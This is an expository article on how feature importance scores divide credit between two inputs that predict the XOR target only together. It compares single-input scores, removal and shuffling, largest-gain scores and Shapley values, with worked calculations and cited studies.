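# The XOR dataset as a test of feature importance: two inputs that matter only together, and how to divide the credit

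## The exclusive-or data and what an importance score measures

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it to test feature importance scores, which are numbers meant to express how much each input variable (a "feature") matters for predicting an output variable (the "target"). XOR is difficult for these scores because neither input alone helps predict the output, while the two together predict it perfectly. People disagree about how to divide the credit between the inputs.

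### The four cases

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, which gives four possible cases. Let Y be the XOR of X1 and X2, so Y = X1(1 − X2) + X2(1 − X1).

| X1 | X2 | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

If X1 = 0, two equally likely rows remain, one with Y = 0 and one with Y = 1, so the probability that Y = 1 is 1/2. The same is true if X1 = 1. Y is therefore independent of X1 and, by the same argument, of X2. But X1 and X2 together determine Y. X1 and X2 are also independent of each other, so all three variables are pairwise independent, as Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*.

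X1 is useless alone because X2 is a fair coin, and vice versa. If X2 came up 1 nine times in ten, Y would equal 1 with probability 0.9 when X1 = 0 and 0.1 when X1 = 1, so X1 would be a good predictor on its own.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Y is a fair coin flip, so it has one bit of uncertainty. X1 alone and X2 alone each have zero mutual information with Y, but the pair has 1 bit. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, use the same figures to illustrate synergy, which is information about the target available only from inputs taken together.

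A better statistic for single inputs would not help, because Y has no marginal dependence on either input (dependence on that input alone, ignoring the other). *MINERVA* (2025) states a more general lemma, that any method scoring inputs one at a time must fail when the target depends on whether two of many independent discrete variables are equal. With two fair bits, that target is XOR with its labels swapped. In the accompanying experiment, the two relevant variables are among 30, with 50,000 samples.

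### The value function, and the gain of an input

Most importance scores start, openly or not, from a value function v(S): a number for how well a set S of inputs determines the target. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define it as a reduction in prediction error. Take the error of the best constant guess, which uses no inputs, and subtract the error of the best possible model that uses only the inputs in S. If the error measure is cross-entropy (the usual penalty for probabilistic predictions, based on the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer), v(S) equals the mutual information between Y and the inputs in S. For XOR, in bits, that gives:

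- v(none) = 0
- v(1) = 0
- v(2) = 0
- v(1,2) = 1

Other sensible definitions give the same pattern, sometimes on another scale. With squared error, the best constant guess is 1/2, which has an average error of 1/4. Knowing both inputs reduces the error to zero, so v(1,2) = 1/4 and the other entries stay at 0. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how far the distribution of Y moves when the inputs become available, as a fraction of the furthest it could move. One input alone does not move it, but both together move it from (1/2, 1/2) to certainty, the furthest possible, so v(1,2) = 1.

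In linear regression, the usual value function is R², the share of the target's variance that a linear model explains, as *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) describes. On XOR, R² is zero for each input and for the two together, because no weighted sum of X1 and X2 follows Y. A score based on R² would give neither input any credit, but only because a linear model cannot represent XOR, and that limitation has no bearing on how the credit should be divided. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020) replaced R² with measures that detect non-linear dependence. One of these, distance correlation, is zero only under independence and reaches 1 only when the relationship is linear. On 10,000 rows of XOR data, it was 0.53 for the pair. The size of v(1,2) is therefore partly a convention, and setting it to 1 makes the arithmetic easy. It is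 a fact about the data, however, that v(1,2) is nonzero while v(1) and v(2) are both zero.

The gain of an input is the rise in v when that input joins a given set of others. With two inputs, each has two gains. If X1 comes first, its gain is v(1) − v(none) = 0. If it comes after X2, its gain is v(1,2) − v(2) = 1. X2 has the same two gains. The total to be explained is 1, but the two inputs' gains add up to 0 if each is counted as coming first and 2 if each is counted as coming last.

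Much of the later disagreement arises from which of these gains each method uses, and Covert and colleagues sort existing methods on this basis. Correlations, and models trained on a single input, measure the first gain. The drop in accuracy after retraining a model without one input, or after shuffling that input's column, measures the last gain or something close to it. Other methods use every subset of inputs. The best known of these is the Shapley value, which averages an input's gains over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

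Both gains are valid, and Ewald and colleagues link them to different questions, using the example of a doctor studying several biomarkers for a disease. First gains show which biomarkers are associated with the disease. Last gains show whether a given biomarker is still worth measuring when all the others are available. They hold that no single score can give insight into more than one of these kinds of association. On XOR the two answers differ as much as possible, because neither bit is associated with Y on its own but both are needed to predict it.

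Cloning an input produces the opposite pattern. Let Y equal X1, and add an exact copy of X1 as a second input. Then v(1) = v(2) = v(1,2) = 1, so each input has a first gain of 1 and a last gain of 0, and a method based on removal would score both as useless. Pries and colleagues use both datasets to show that the value of a set can be more than the sum of its parts (XOR) or less (the clone).

### The data, a trained model, or one prediction

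So far v has described the data, assuming the best possible predictor. People who want importance scores usually have a particular trained model in mind, and perhaps a particular prediction. The scores can differ depending on whether they are meant to explain the data, the model or the prediction.

A model that always outputs X1 has learned nothing about XOR and is right in half the cases, no better than guessing. A score that describes the data should rate the two inputs equally, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. A score that describes what drives this model's output should assign all the importance to X1, because X2 never affects the output. A score based on the model's accuracy has no improvement over guessing to divide between the inputs. These scores don't contradict each other, but a bar chart labelled "feature importance" could show any of them.

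Fryer and colleagues built their paper around this distinction. They call a score model-independent if it describes dependence in the data without fitting a model. They divide the rest into scores that probe one fitted model and scores that require refitting the model repeatedly with different inputs. In the journal version, *Model independent feature attributions* (2021), they also object that a statement such as "this feature is important for determining Y" often leaves open whether it concerns the model or the process that generated the data. Covert and colleagues use separate value functions for the best possible model and the model at hand for the same reason. The two functions agree when the model at hand is optimal.

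For a single prediction, v has to describe one row. Suppose a perfect XOR model receives X1 = 1 and X2 = 0 and outputs 1. If neither bit is known, the average output over all four cases is 1/2. If only X1 = 1 is known, X2 could still be either value, so the average is still 1/2. The same is true if only X2 is known. Knowing both bits raises the output to 1, an increase of 1/2. For the row (1, 1), where the output is 0, knowing both bits lowers it by 1/2. Each row therefore follows the same pattern as the whole dataset, in which only the two bits together change the value, but the change is half as large and its sign depends on the row. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) carries out this calculation for the XOR of three bits surrounded by irrelevant "spectator" inputs, where averaging over any one of the three relevant bits returns the output to 1/2.

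The model's output rises by 1/2 in two rows and falls by 1/2 in the other two, so the signed scores average to zero, and someone who relied on that average would conclude that the inputs don't matter. Averaging absolute values avoids this, as does scoring each row by the probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of by its output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that the logarithm of that probability matches, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information, which is the single-case version of mutual information. For XOR, the probability of the correct answer goes from 1/2 to 1 in every row, a gain of exactly one bit, so the average gain is also one bit, which is the mutual information for the full dataset.

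All of these calculations average over the two possible values of a missing bit with equal weight. Setting the missing bit to a fixed value, such as 0, gives different numbers.

### How XOR became a test

Real datasets are poor for checking importance scores because nobody knows the right answer. With XOR, the tester chooses the function and the distribution, and can calculate every quantity by hand from four rows. The marginal signal is also exactly zero in theory, so a method that looks only at single inputs has no weak signal to rely on. In a random sample of 10,000 rows, however, the estimated probability of Y = 1 given X1 = 0 will typically differ from 1/2 by about 0.007. Pries and colleagues avoid this by building their test data with every combination equally often. Because the inputs are independent, scores that do badly on XOR do so because of the function itself, not correlation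 between the inputs. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) calls XOR a classical example for this reason.

The dataset does not by itself give the tester the right division of credit. Pries and colleagues consider their expected scores natural and defensible, but concede that what counts as "correct" remains subjective. I think that concession matters more than it seems to, because two methods can agree on every entry of v and still return different scores.

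XOR entered this literature through feature selection, the task of deciding which inputs to keep. Kira and Rendell (1992), in *A Practical Approach to Feature Selection*, tested their selection algorithm, Relief, on parity, the extension of XOR to more bits. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, used XOR to test the definitions of relevance then in use. Their "Correlated XOR" has five input bits. Y is the XOR of X1 and X2, while X4 is the negation of X2 and X5 the negation of X3. One definition, which counts an input as relevant if it changes the odds of Y on its own, made all five irrelevant. Another made all five relevant, including X3 and X5, which are unrelated to Y. Two more made only X1 relevant, since X2 and X4 can each replace the other. John and colleagues concluded that relevance needs two degrees. An input is strongly relevant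 if removing it always reduces accuracy, and weakly relevant if it helps only when combined with some subsets of the other inputs. In plain XOR both inputs are strongly relevant.

In an experiment from the same paper, the difference between first and last gains decides the outcome. The target was the parity of five bits, with five random bits added as distractors. A decision-tree learner trained on 100 of the 1,024 possible cases had a test error of 50%, the same as guessing. Backward elimination, which starts with all the inputs and discards them one by one, reduced the error to 0%. Forward selection, which starts with none and adds one at a time, did not improve it significantly, as expected when every first gain is zero.

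The best-known version of the example comes from Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*. They placed a cluster of points at each corner of a square and labelled the clusters by the XOR rule. The two classes overlap completely on either axis alone but separate easily when both are used. They concluded that two variables that are useless by themselves can be useful together, so a filter that ranks variables one at a time may discard the ones that matter.

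For feature selection, it is enough to know that both inputs should be kept. An importance score must also give each input a number, and there is no consensus on what those numbers should be. In 2020, Fryer and colleagues took XOR from feature selection and used it to test importance scores. They looked for equal scores, reasoning that the two inputs are equally important in determining Y. In 2023, Pries and colleagues noted that requiring equal scores does not determine their value. They required exactly 1/2 for each input and compared 468 existing methods against properties of this kind.

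With v(1,2) = 1, five answers have had defenders:

- Zero for each input, because neither bit alone changes the odds of Y.
- One for each input, because losing either bit loses everything.
- One half for each, because the total is 1 and the two bits play the same part.
- Nothing for either bit and 1 for the pair, because only the combination predicts Y.
- Unequal shares, even 1 and 0, because something outside the formula, such as the order in which the inputs arrive, sets the two bits apart.

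## Zero credit for each input, or full credit for each

People who give each input a credit of zero, or each a credit of one, are counting a single gain and ignoring the other. A bit's gain is zero when it comes first and one when it comes last.

### Each input on its own

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the first gain marginal importance. Ewald and colleagues call it leave-one-covariate-in when it comes from training a model on that input alone. Geneticists use scores of this kind in genome-wide association studies, which test DNA variants one at a time for links to a disease.

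The score is most useful for deciding whether to take one measurement and nothing else. Suppose a clinic can afford only one blood test, and a disease follows the XOR rule on two markers. After testing for either marker, the doctor knows no more about the disease than before, so zero is the right score for that test.

Zero is also defensible as a statement about causes. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, prove that a randomised input is independent of the target exactly when setting it to different values leaves the target's distribution unchanged. The XOR bits are coin flips, so the result applies to them. A trial that set X1 to 0 for half its participants and to 1 for the rest, and never recorded X2, would find Y = 1 in about half of each group. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* also notes that an XOR input has a flat average effect as well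 as a flat association. However, changing X1 from 0 to 1 changes Y for every participant, raising it if X2 = 0 and lowering it if X2 = 1, and these effects cancel in the average.

Scoring combinations of inputs takes much more computation than scoring inputs singly. With 1,000 inputs, scoring each one takes 1,000 small models, scoring every pair takes 499,500, and scoring every triple takes about 166 million. Pairs also need more data. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, derives a sample size sufficient to estimate all the pair scores reliably. It grows in proportion to the number of cells in each pair's table, but only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. If each input has four bins and the target has two classes, a single input's table has 8 cells and a pair's has 32. Scoring every pair would still miss the parity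 of three bits, where every pair is as uninformative as every single bit. Krishnamoorthy's system, which scores pairs, did worse on datasets that needed higher-order combinations.

Single-input scores can also do well on real data. Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, ranked 50 genes by their importance for telling apart four subtypes of breast cancer in 571 patients. Earlier research had linked ten of the genes to the disease, and each method was graded on how near the top it ranked those ten, with a maximum grade of 1. For the top three places, single-input scores achieved 1.00, Shapley values 0.77 and removal scores 0.30. For the top ten, the grades were 0.77, 0.73 and 0.28. Catav and colleagues infer that the dataset has no significant synergies that logistic regression can detect. This is weak evidence against synergy in general, because a plain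 logistic regression cannot represent XOR and would have missed an XOR pair among the genes.

### What single-input screening throws away

*Conditional vs Marginal Importance on the XOR dataset*, a worked example in the documentation of HiDimStat, a Python library for variable importance, compares the two kinds of score. It draws 400 points with two independent, normally distributed inputs and sets Y = 1 when exactly one of them is positive. The classifier is a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can learn curved boundaries. When trained on either input alone and tested over five folds of the data, it has an accuracy of about 0.5, which is chance.

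For the conditional score, the classifier trains on both inputs. The code then replaces one input's values with new ones that preserve its relationship to the other input, repeats this 50 times, and records how much the error rises. Both inputs score far above zero. The chart's two panels use different units (accuracy on the left, rise in error on the right), so the lengths of the boxes are not comparable across them. The meaningful comparison is between each panel and its own null value, which is 0.5 on the left and 0 on the right.

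Krishnamoorthy generalizes this failure. He considers pairs in which each input has less than some small amount ε of mutual information with the target, while the two together have much more. Suppose a method gives each input a priority that rises continuously with its own mutual information and is zero when that information is zero. As ε approaches zero, so do the priorities of both inputs. A selection stage that keeps only the highest priorities will therefore tend to drop the pair before anyone evaluates the two inputs together. The one-line proof uses only the continuity of the priority function at zero. He describes the result as a structural tendency, strongest in methods that mine data for patterns after ranking single inputs. Methods that look for pairs in the errors left over by a simpler model partly avoid this problem, though an XOR pair must still compete there with every other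 pair.

For exact XOR, ε is zero, so the single-input scores of the two XOR bits differ from those of irrelevant coin flips only by sampling noise. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 inputs, of which two are the XOR bits and 998 are irrelevant coin flips. A screen that keeps the 50 inputs with the highest single-input scores will keep both XOR bits about once in 400 tries.

The main objection to zero credit is that an XOR bit gets the same score as a coin flip that has nothing to do with Y. The reply is that the score was never meant for distinguishing them. Raskutti and colleagues do not look for one correct definition of importance, and they use XOR to show where one definition stops implying another. If an input is independent of the others and gives no further information about Y once they are known, it also gives none on its own. The reverse does not follow without a further assumption, such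 as the absence of interactions, because an XOR bit gives no information on its own but does once the other bit is known. So zero is correct for someone who can use only one input, but it is not a reason to delete the column.

### What is lost without the input

Removal importance measures the gain from adding an input last, or approximately that gain. One way to compute it is refitting, which trains a new model on the remaining inputs. Refitting is also called leave-one-covariate-out or, in machine learning, an ablation study. Another way is shuffling, which keeps the same model but gives each row another row's value for one input.

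On XOR, a model with both bits has a squared error of 0. If the model is refitted without X1, its best prediction is a constant 1/2, and the error rises to 0.25. This equals the variance of Y, so removing X1 loses everything the full model explained. Removing X2 instead has the same effect.

If we keep the perfect model and shuffle X1, the shuffled bit equals the original in half the rows, and the prediction is still right. In the other half the bit is flipped, so the model outputs the opposite of Y, with a squared error of 1. The mean squared error is 0.5, twice the loss from refitting.

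| Error measure | Both inputs | Refitted without X1 | X1 shuffled, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Share of wrong answers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy, in bits | 0 | 1 | infinite |

The infinite entry arises because the perfect model gives the right answer a probability of zero in half the shuffled rows. Ewald and colleagues also derive this value, and use it to prove that a high shuffling score does not imply that the input alone is associated with the target, even when the inputs are independent.

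Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, prove that the factor of two holds for any best-possible model under squared error, provided the replacement values preserve the input's relationship to the other inputs. An ordinary shuffle meets that condition for XOR because the bits are independent. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) notes the same link between unrestricted shuffling and the variance an input accounts for when inputs are independent. In XOR, the factor arises because the refitted model can predict 1/2, while the fixed model still outputs 0 or 1 based on a meaningless bit.

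Anyone who reads the shuffling score as a share of variance would therefore conclude that X1 explains 200% of the variance of Y. Halving the score fixes this. The refitting loss needs no such correction. Dividing it by the explained variance gives the total Sobol index in *MDA for random forests* (2021), which equals 1 for each XOR input.

Some researchers think refitting and shuffling should not be compared at all. Reyero Lobo and colleagues quote Christoph Molnar, who holds that refitting shows how a learning algorithm reacts when an input is removed, rather than describing a single model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues answer that a model normally stands in for the process behind the data, and that both procedures estimate the same property of that process. Their answer depends on the model having learned the rule. If a model has failed to learn XOR and outputs 1/2 everywhere, shuffling either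 column changes nothing, so both bits score zero.

### Does removal justify full credit?

Reyero Lobo and colleagues defend removal scores with what they call a minimal axiom, which says that an importance score should be zero exactly when the input is independent of the target given all the other inputs. The axiom follows a definition by Covert and colleagues, who call an input important if its absence makes the model perform worse. On XOR, the axiom rules out zero credit because each bit determines the target once the other is known.

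The axiom is also an argument against averaging over all sets of inputs, at least when inputs are correlated. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give an example with two normally distributed inputs whose correlation is 0.6, where the target is a multiple of the first input. Shapley values give the second input some credit because it helps predict the target in sets that don't include the first. A scientist could mistake that credit for a discovery. A removal score correctly gives the second input zero.

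For independent XOR bits, though, the axiom allows either half or full credit for each bit, because it only specifies when a score must be zero. The better argument for full credit is that the score is easy to interpret. A removal score of 1 means that prediction without this input is no better than a guess. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report a complaint by Verdinelli and Wasserman that a Shapley value has no such interpretation, because it is a weighted mixture of gains in many contexts.

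The usual objection to removal scores is that an input's score falls when another input carries the same information. Catav and colleagues point out that adding an exact copy of one XOR input lowers that input's removal score from full credit to zero. Redundancy is probably also why removal did so badly on the breast cancer genes, many of which are strongly correlated. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that no input is an exact function of the others, and they suggest filtering out repeats or choosing one representative from each group. A defender of removal can also accept the zero, since an input is not necessary when the data contain a copy of it. But that score doesn't help a biologist who wants to know whether the gene has anything to do with the disease.

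### The largest gain in any context

That biologist is the person Catav and colleagues have in mind. An earlier version of their paper, by Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), contrasts a scientist studying a disease with an engineer checking a model. If several genes carry the same information, the scientist should regard them as equally important, while the engineer cares only about the ones the model uses. For the scientist's purpose they propose Marginal Contribution Feature Importance, which scores an input by its largest gain over any set of other inputs:

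I(f) = max over S of [v(S with f) − v(S)]

Each XOR bit has gains of 0 and 1, so each scores 1.

Three axioms lead to this formula, on the assumption that adding inputs never lowers v:

- **Marginal contribution:** an input's score is at least its gain when added to all the other inputs.
- **Elimination:** deleting some inputs from the dataset can never raise the scores of those that remain.
- **Minimalism:** among all the scores that satisfy the other two axioms, take the smallest.

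Catav and colleagues use XOR to justify elimination. The importance of X1 shows only when X2 is present, so deleting X2 must be allowed to lower the score of X1. Conversely, they argue that once an input has shown high predictive power in some context, learning about more inputs does not take away that power.

Only one score satisfies all the axioms. To prove this, we take an input f and the set S to which adding f gives the largest gain. If we delete every input outside S except f, the score of f cannot rise, by the elimination axiom. S now contains all the other inputs, so by the marginal contribution axiom the score of f is at least its gain over S. Its original score must therefore have been at least that large. This holds for any score that satisfies these two axioms, and minimalism picks the smallest value allowed, which is the largest gain itself.

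XOR supports only part of the elimination axiom. It shows that deleting an input can lower another's score, which nobody disputes. This happens under half credit too, where deleting X2 lowers the score of X1 from 1/2 to 0. The methods disagree about whether deleting an input may ever raise another's score, and XOR gives no reason to think it must not. Half credit fails on XOR because it violates the marginal contribution axiom, which requires a score of at least 1 for each bit before any input is deleted. Someone who thinks the bits should share the credit will reject that axiom.

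### The argument from copies

The argument against averaging comes from redundant inputs. Catav and colleagues take three independent fair bits with Y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3), and use mutual information as the value function. The Shapley values are 0.65 for f1 and 0.15 each for f2 and f3. When they add three more copies of f1, its Shapley value drops to 0.15, while f2 and f3 rise to 0.18 each and become the top-ranked inputs, although the relation between the bits and Y has not changed.

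| Score | f1 before copying | Each copy of f1 after | f2 and f3 before (each) | f2 and f3 after (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input alone | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Removal | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Largest gain | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A scientist who suspects a biochemical pathway will measure many of its molecules. With Shapley values, the extra measurements could push all of them down the ranking and make the suspicion look wrong. Catav and colleagues saw this effect in the breast cancer data in 2020. When they added three duplicates of the top gene, it fell in the Shapley ranking and the third-placed gene rose to first. The top five in the largest-gain ranking stayed the same.

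One defense of averaging is that the four copies of f1 still have about 0.60 between them, close to the original 0.65, so adding up the credit for columns that measure the same thing recovers most of it. This works when the analyst knows which columns belong together, but with thousands of partly correlated genes, that is often what the analyst is trying to find out.

Catav and colleagues combined the two problems in an experiment with a three-way XOR. They drew six inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and let Y be the sign of the product of the first three, with slight noise added to the first input. Inputs scored on their own got zero throughout. The largest gain, Shapley values and removal all identified the three relevant inputs and gave them equal scores. When the researchers added two more noisy versions of the first input, its score fell under Shapley values and removal but not under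 the largest gain. The largest-gain score also comes with a context, the set of inputs in which the largest gain occurs. For every version of the first input, the context was the other two inputs in the product. In plain XOR, the context of X1 is X2, so the analyst learns which input X1 must be combined with.

### Objections to the largest gain

In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022) share the aim of the score and keep the elimination axiom because new inputs can reveal synergy, but they find three faults in the score.

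The most obvious problem is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs a model for every subset of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Janssen and colleagues could process 19 inputs in one hour. They raised this to 130 by assuming that no context needs more than two inputs, but that shortcut would miss the parity of four bits, where each bit needs the other three. Catav and colleagues instead sample random orders of the inputs, 32,768 of them for the 50 genes. The largest gain found in a sample is only a lower bound on the true largest gain, so sampling may miss a rare but essential context.

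A second fault appears when interacting inputs are also correlated. Janssen and colleagues added an XOR-like term, the sign of x1 × x2, to their target and gave x1 and x2 a shared component. These two inputs should then have outranked the other two, but the largest-gain score rated all four about the same. Adding x2 to the context brings in the interaction, but x2 also supplies some of the information that x1 would otherwise have contributed. This problem does not arise when the XOR bits are independent.

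The largest-gain score's most important fault for XOR is that it gives credit to inputs unrelated to the target. Janssen and colleagues repeated the breast cancer test after shuffling the values of the 40 randomly chosen genes among the patients, which should have destroyed any connection with the disease. The score still gave all 40 a positive median importance. Noise is a likely reason, since the largest of many noisy gains will usually be above zero even if every true gain is zero.

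More data would not fix every case, because an input can be unrelated to the target and still help predict it by cancelling out noise in another input. Janssen and colleagues therefore propose that an input should get credit only if it causes the target, is caused by it, or shares a cause with it, directly or through other variables.

By that standard, the XOR table alone does not show whether X1 deserves any credit. The three columns are interchangeable, because if Y is the XOR of X1 and X2, then X2 is also the XOR of X1 and Y. The same table, with the same probabilities, would arise if X1 and Y were separate coin flips and X2 were calculated from them. X1 would then have no causal connection with Y, yet both removal and the largest gain would give it full credit. Catav and colleagues could fairly reply that their score measures predictive power, which X1 has in either case. But a scientist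 can then infer less from a score of 1 about how the target came about.

Janssen and colleagues instead transform all the other inputs so that they carry no information about the one being scored, and then measure that input's gain over the transformed set. With linear regression as the transformation, their method correctly gave a median score of zero to 39 of the 40 shuffled genes and handled about 4,000 inputs in an hour. On XOR, X2 is already independent of X1, so no transformation is needed and each bit again scores 1.

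Full credit for each bit also adds up to more than the total. Each bit has a removal score of 1, but removing both lowers the value by only 1, because X2 is worthless once X1 is gone. Catav and colleagues prove that their scores always add up to at least the value of all the inputs together, and they accept that the sum may be more.

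## Half the credit for each input

An XOR input adds 0 when it is included first and 1 when it is included last. The Shapley value averages these two gains, giving each input 1/2. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players form groups ("coalitions") and every group has a known payoff. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In feature importance, the inputs are the players and v(S) is the payoff of the set S.

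### Averaging over the orders

Suppose the inputs arrive one at a time, and each receives the gain it brings on arrival. XOR has two possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Gain of X1 | Gain of X2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, then X2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X2, then X1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The second input to arrive always gets everything, and each input is second in half the orders. The general formula for d inputs groups the orders by which inputs arrive before input i:

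φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S precede i in a random order. There are |S|! ways to arrange the inputs before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of d! orders.

With d = 2, the set S is either empty or contains only the other input, and both cases have a weight of 1/2. The score of X1 is therefore:

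φ(1) = 1/2 × (0 − 0) + 1/2 × (1 − 0) = (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2

The calculation for X2 is the same. For the parity of d bits, only the last bit added has a nonzero gain, so each bit's score is 1/d.

### Which axioms matter for XOR

The formula does not explain why every order should count equally. The usual justification is a theorem that only one score satisfies a short list of axioms for every possible value function. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the list in its common form, with v(none) = 0:

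- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to the value of all the inputs together.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs with the same gain in every set of the others receive the same score.
- **Dummy:** an input whose gain is zero in every set receives a score of zero.
- **Linearity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, each input's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

Symmetry and efficiency are enough to determine the scores for XOR. The only set that contains neither X1 nor X2 is the empty set, and each input adds 0 to it, so symmetry requires equal scores. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to 1, so each input gets 1/2. The dummy axiom doesn't apply because each input adds 1 when it comes last, and linearity doesn't apply because there is only one value function.

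The dummy and linearity axioms extend the answer to larger problems. Suppose the target has two parts, the XOR of X1 and X2 and a third independent coin flip, X3. The three inputs together have 2 bits of mutual information with the target, 1 for each part. By the dummy axiom, X3 gets no credit for the first part, and X1 and X2 get none for the second. By linearity, each input's total credit is the sum of its credit for the two parts, so X1 and X2 get 1/2 bit each and X3 gets 1 bit.

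The proof that the Shapley value is unique works the same way. Sarpong and Commey explain that every value function is a weighted sum of simple ones called unanimity games. In the unanimity game for a group of inputs T, every set that contains all of T has value 1, and every other set has value 0. The dummy axiom gives zero credit to inputs outside T, and symmetry and efficiency give 1/|T| to each input inside it. By linearity, the credits for any value function are the same weighted sum of the credits for its unanimity games. XOR's value function is the unanimity game for two inputs, so anyone who rejects half credit on XOR rejects a basic step of the proof, and with it the axiomatic case for Shapley values on more complicated data.

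Sources list the axioms differently, which can hide the role of efficiency. According to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Shapley's original three were efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Under his version of efficiency, if only the inputs in T ever affect v, their scores sum to v(T). This covers the dummy axiom too, since adding a useless input to T must leave the sum unchanged. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) also lists three axioms, but they are symmetry, dummy and additivity (the part of linearity that concerns sums). It leaves out efficiency because it defines the Shapley value from the start as a way to allocate the total.

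### One interaction term, divided equally

The same answer follows without any orders of arrival. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, describe a route that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. It first breaks v into interaction terms (Harsanyi dividends), each of which is the value that a set of inputs creates jointly and no smaller set creates. The interaction term of a set is its value minus the interaction terms of all the smaller sets inside it. For XOR this gives:

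- Term for X1: v(1) − v(none) = 0
- Term for X2: v(2) − v(none) = 0
- Term for the pair: v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

The Shapley value divides every interaction term equally among the inputs in its set. XOR has one nonzero term, which is worth 1 and includes both inputs, so each input gets 1/2.

Three quite different datasets with two inputs have the same Shapley values under Pries and colleagues' value function, so half credit for each input is not enough to tell how the inputs determine Y. The first dataset is XOR. In the second, which Pries and colleagues use as a test case, a random switch decides which input fixes Y, and each input's value also reveals the position of the switch. If the switch selects X1 with probability p, the scores are p for X1 and 1 − p for X2. The table uses p = 1/2. In the third, Y equals X1 and X2 is a copy of X1.

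| Dataset | Value of each input alone | Value of the pair | Interaction term of the pair | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Random switch | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Copy | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |

In the first dataset the inputs are useful only together, in the second they contribute separately, and in the third either one can replace the other. Two scores of 1/2 are not enough to identify the dataset, but either the single-input scores or the removal scores are. An input alone scores 0, 1/2 and 1 in the three datasets respectively, and its removal scores 1, 1/2 and 0.

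In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove a related limit for Shapley scores of single predictions. One can reliably answer questions about a model from these scores only if the possible models contain no interactions between inputs. With interactions, one cannot tell synergy from redundancy using the scores. As a practical check, Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model, which sums a separate function of each input. If it matches the original model's accuracy, Shapley scores can generally be trusted on that data. XOR fails this check because the additive model with the lowest squared error predicts 1/2 in all four rows, while a model that uses both bits together makes no errors.

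### The Berkelmans-Pries method

Pries and colleagues' importance method puts a measure of dependence into the Shapley formula as the value function. Berkelmans, Bhulai and colleagues (2022), in *The BP Dependency Function*, had introduced that measure the year before. For discrete variables, it starts from the average change in the distribution of Y when X becomes known:

UD(X, Y) = sum over x of p(x) × [sum over y of |p(y given x) − p(y)|]

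The dependence of Y on X is this change as a fraction of the largest that any variable could produce:

Dep(Y | X) = UD(X, Y) / UD(Y, Y)

The denominator equals 2 × (1 − sum over y of p(y)²). Berkelmans and colleagues prove that in the discrete case a variable reaches this maximum exactly when it determines Y.

For XOR, the denominator is 2 × (1 − 1/4 − 1/4) = 1. Knowing X1 doesn't change the probabilities of Y, so Dep(Y | X1) = 0. Knowing both bits moves the probability of one value of Y from 1/2 to 1 and that of the other from 1/2 to 0. These absolute changes sum to 1 in each of the four rows, so Dep(Y | X1, X2) = 1. The measure is asymmetric by design: learning Y only narrows the pair of bits from four possibilities to two, so the dependence of the pair on Y is 2/3.

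Berkelmans and colleagues designed the measure to meet a list of requirements. One is that it should be zero exactly when the variables are independent, which is not true of ordinary correlation. Another sets the meaning of values between 0 and 1. If X gives the value of one of several independent variables, chosen at random, and the chosen variable is Y with probability 0.3, then the dependence of Y on X should be 0.3. Mutual information divided by the uncertainty of Y does not meet this second requirement, although it agrees with the new measure on XOR.

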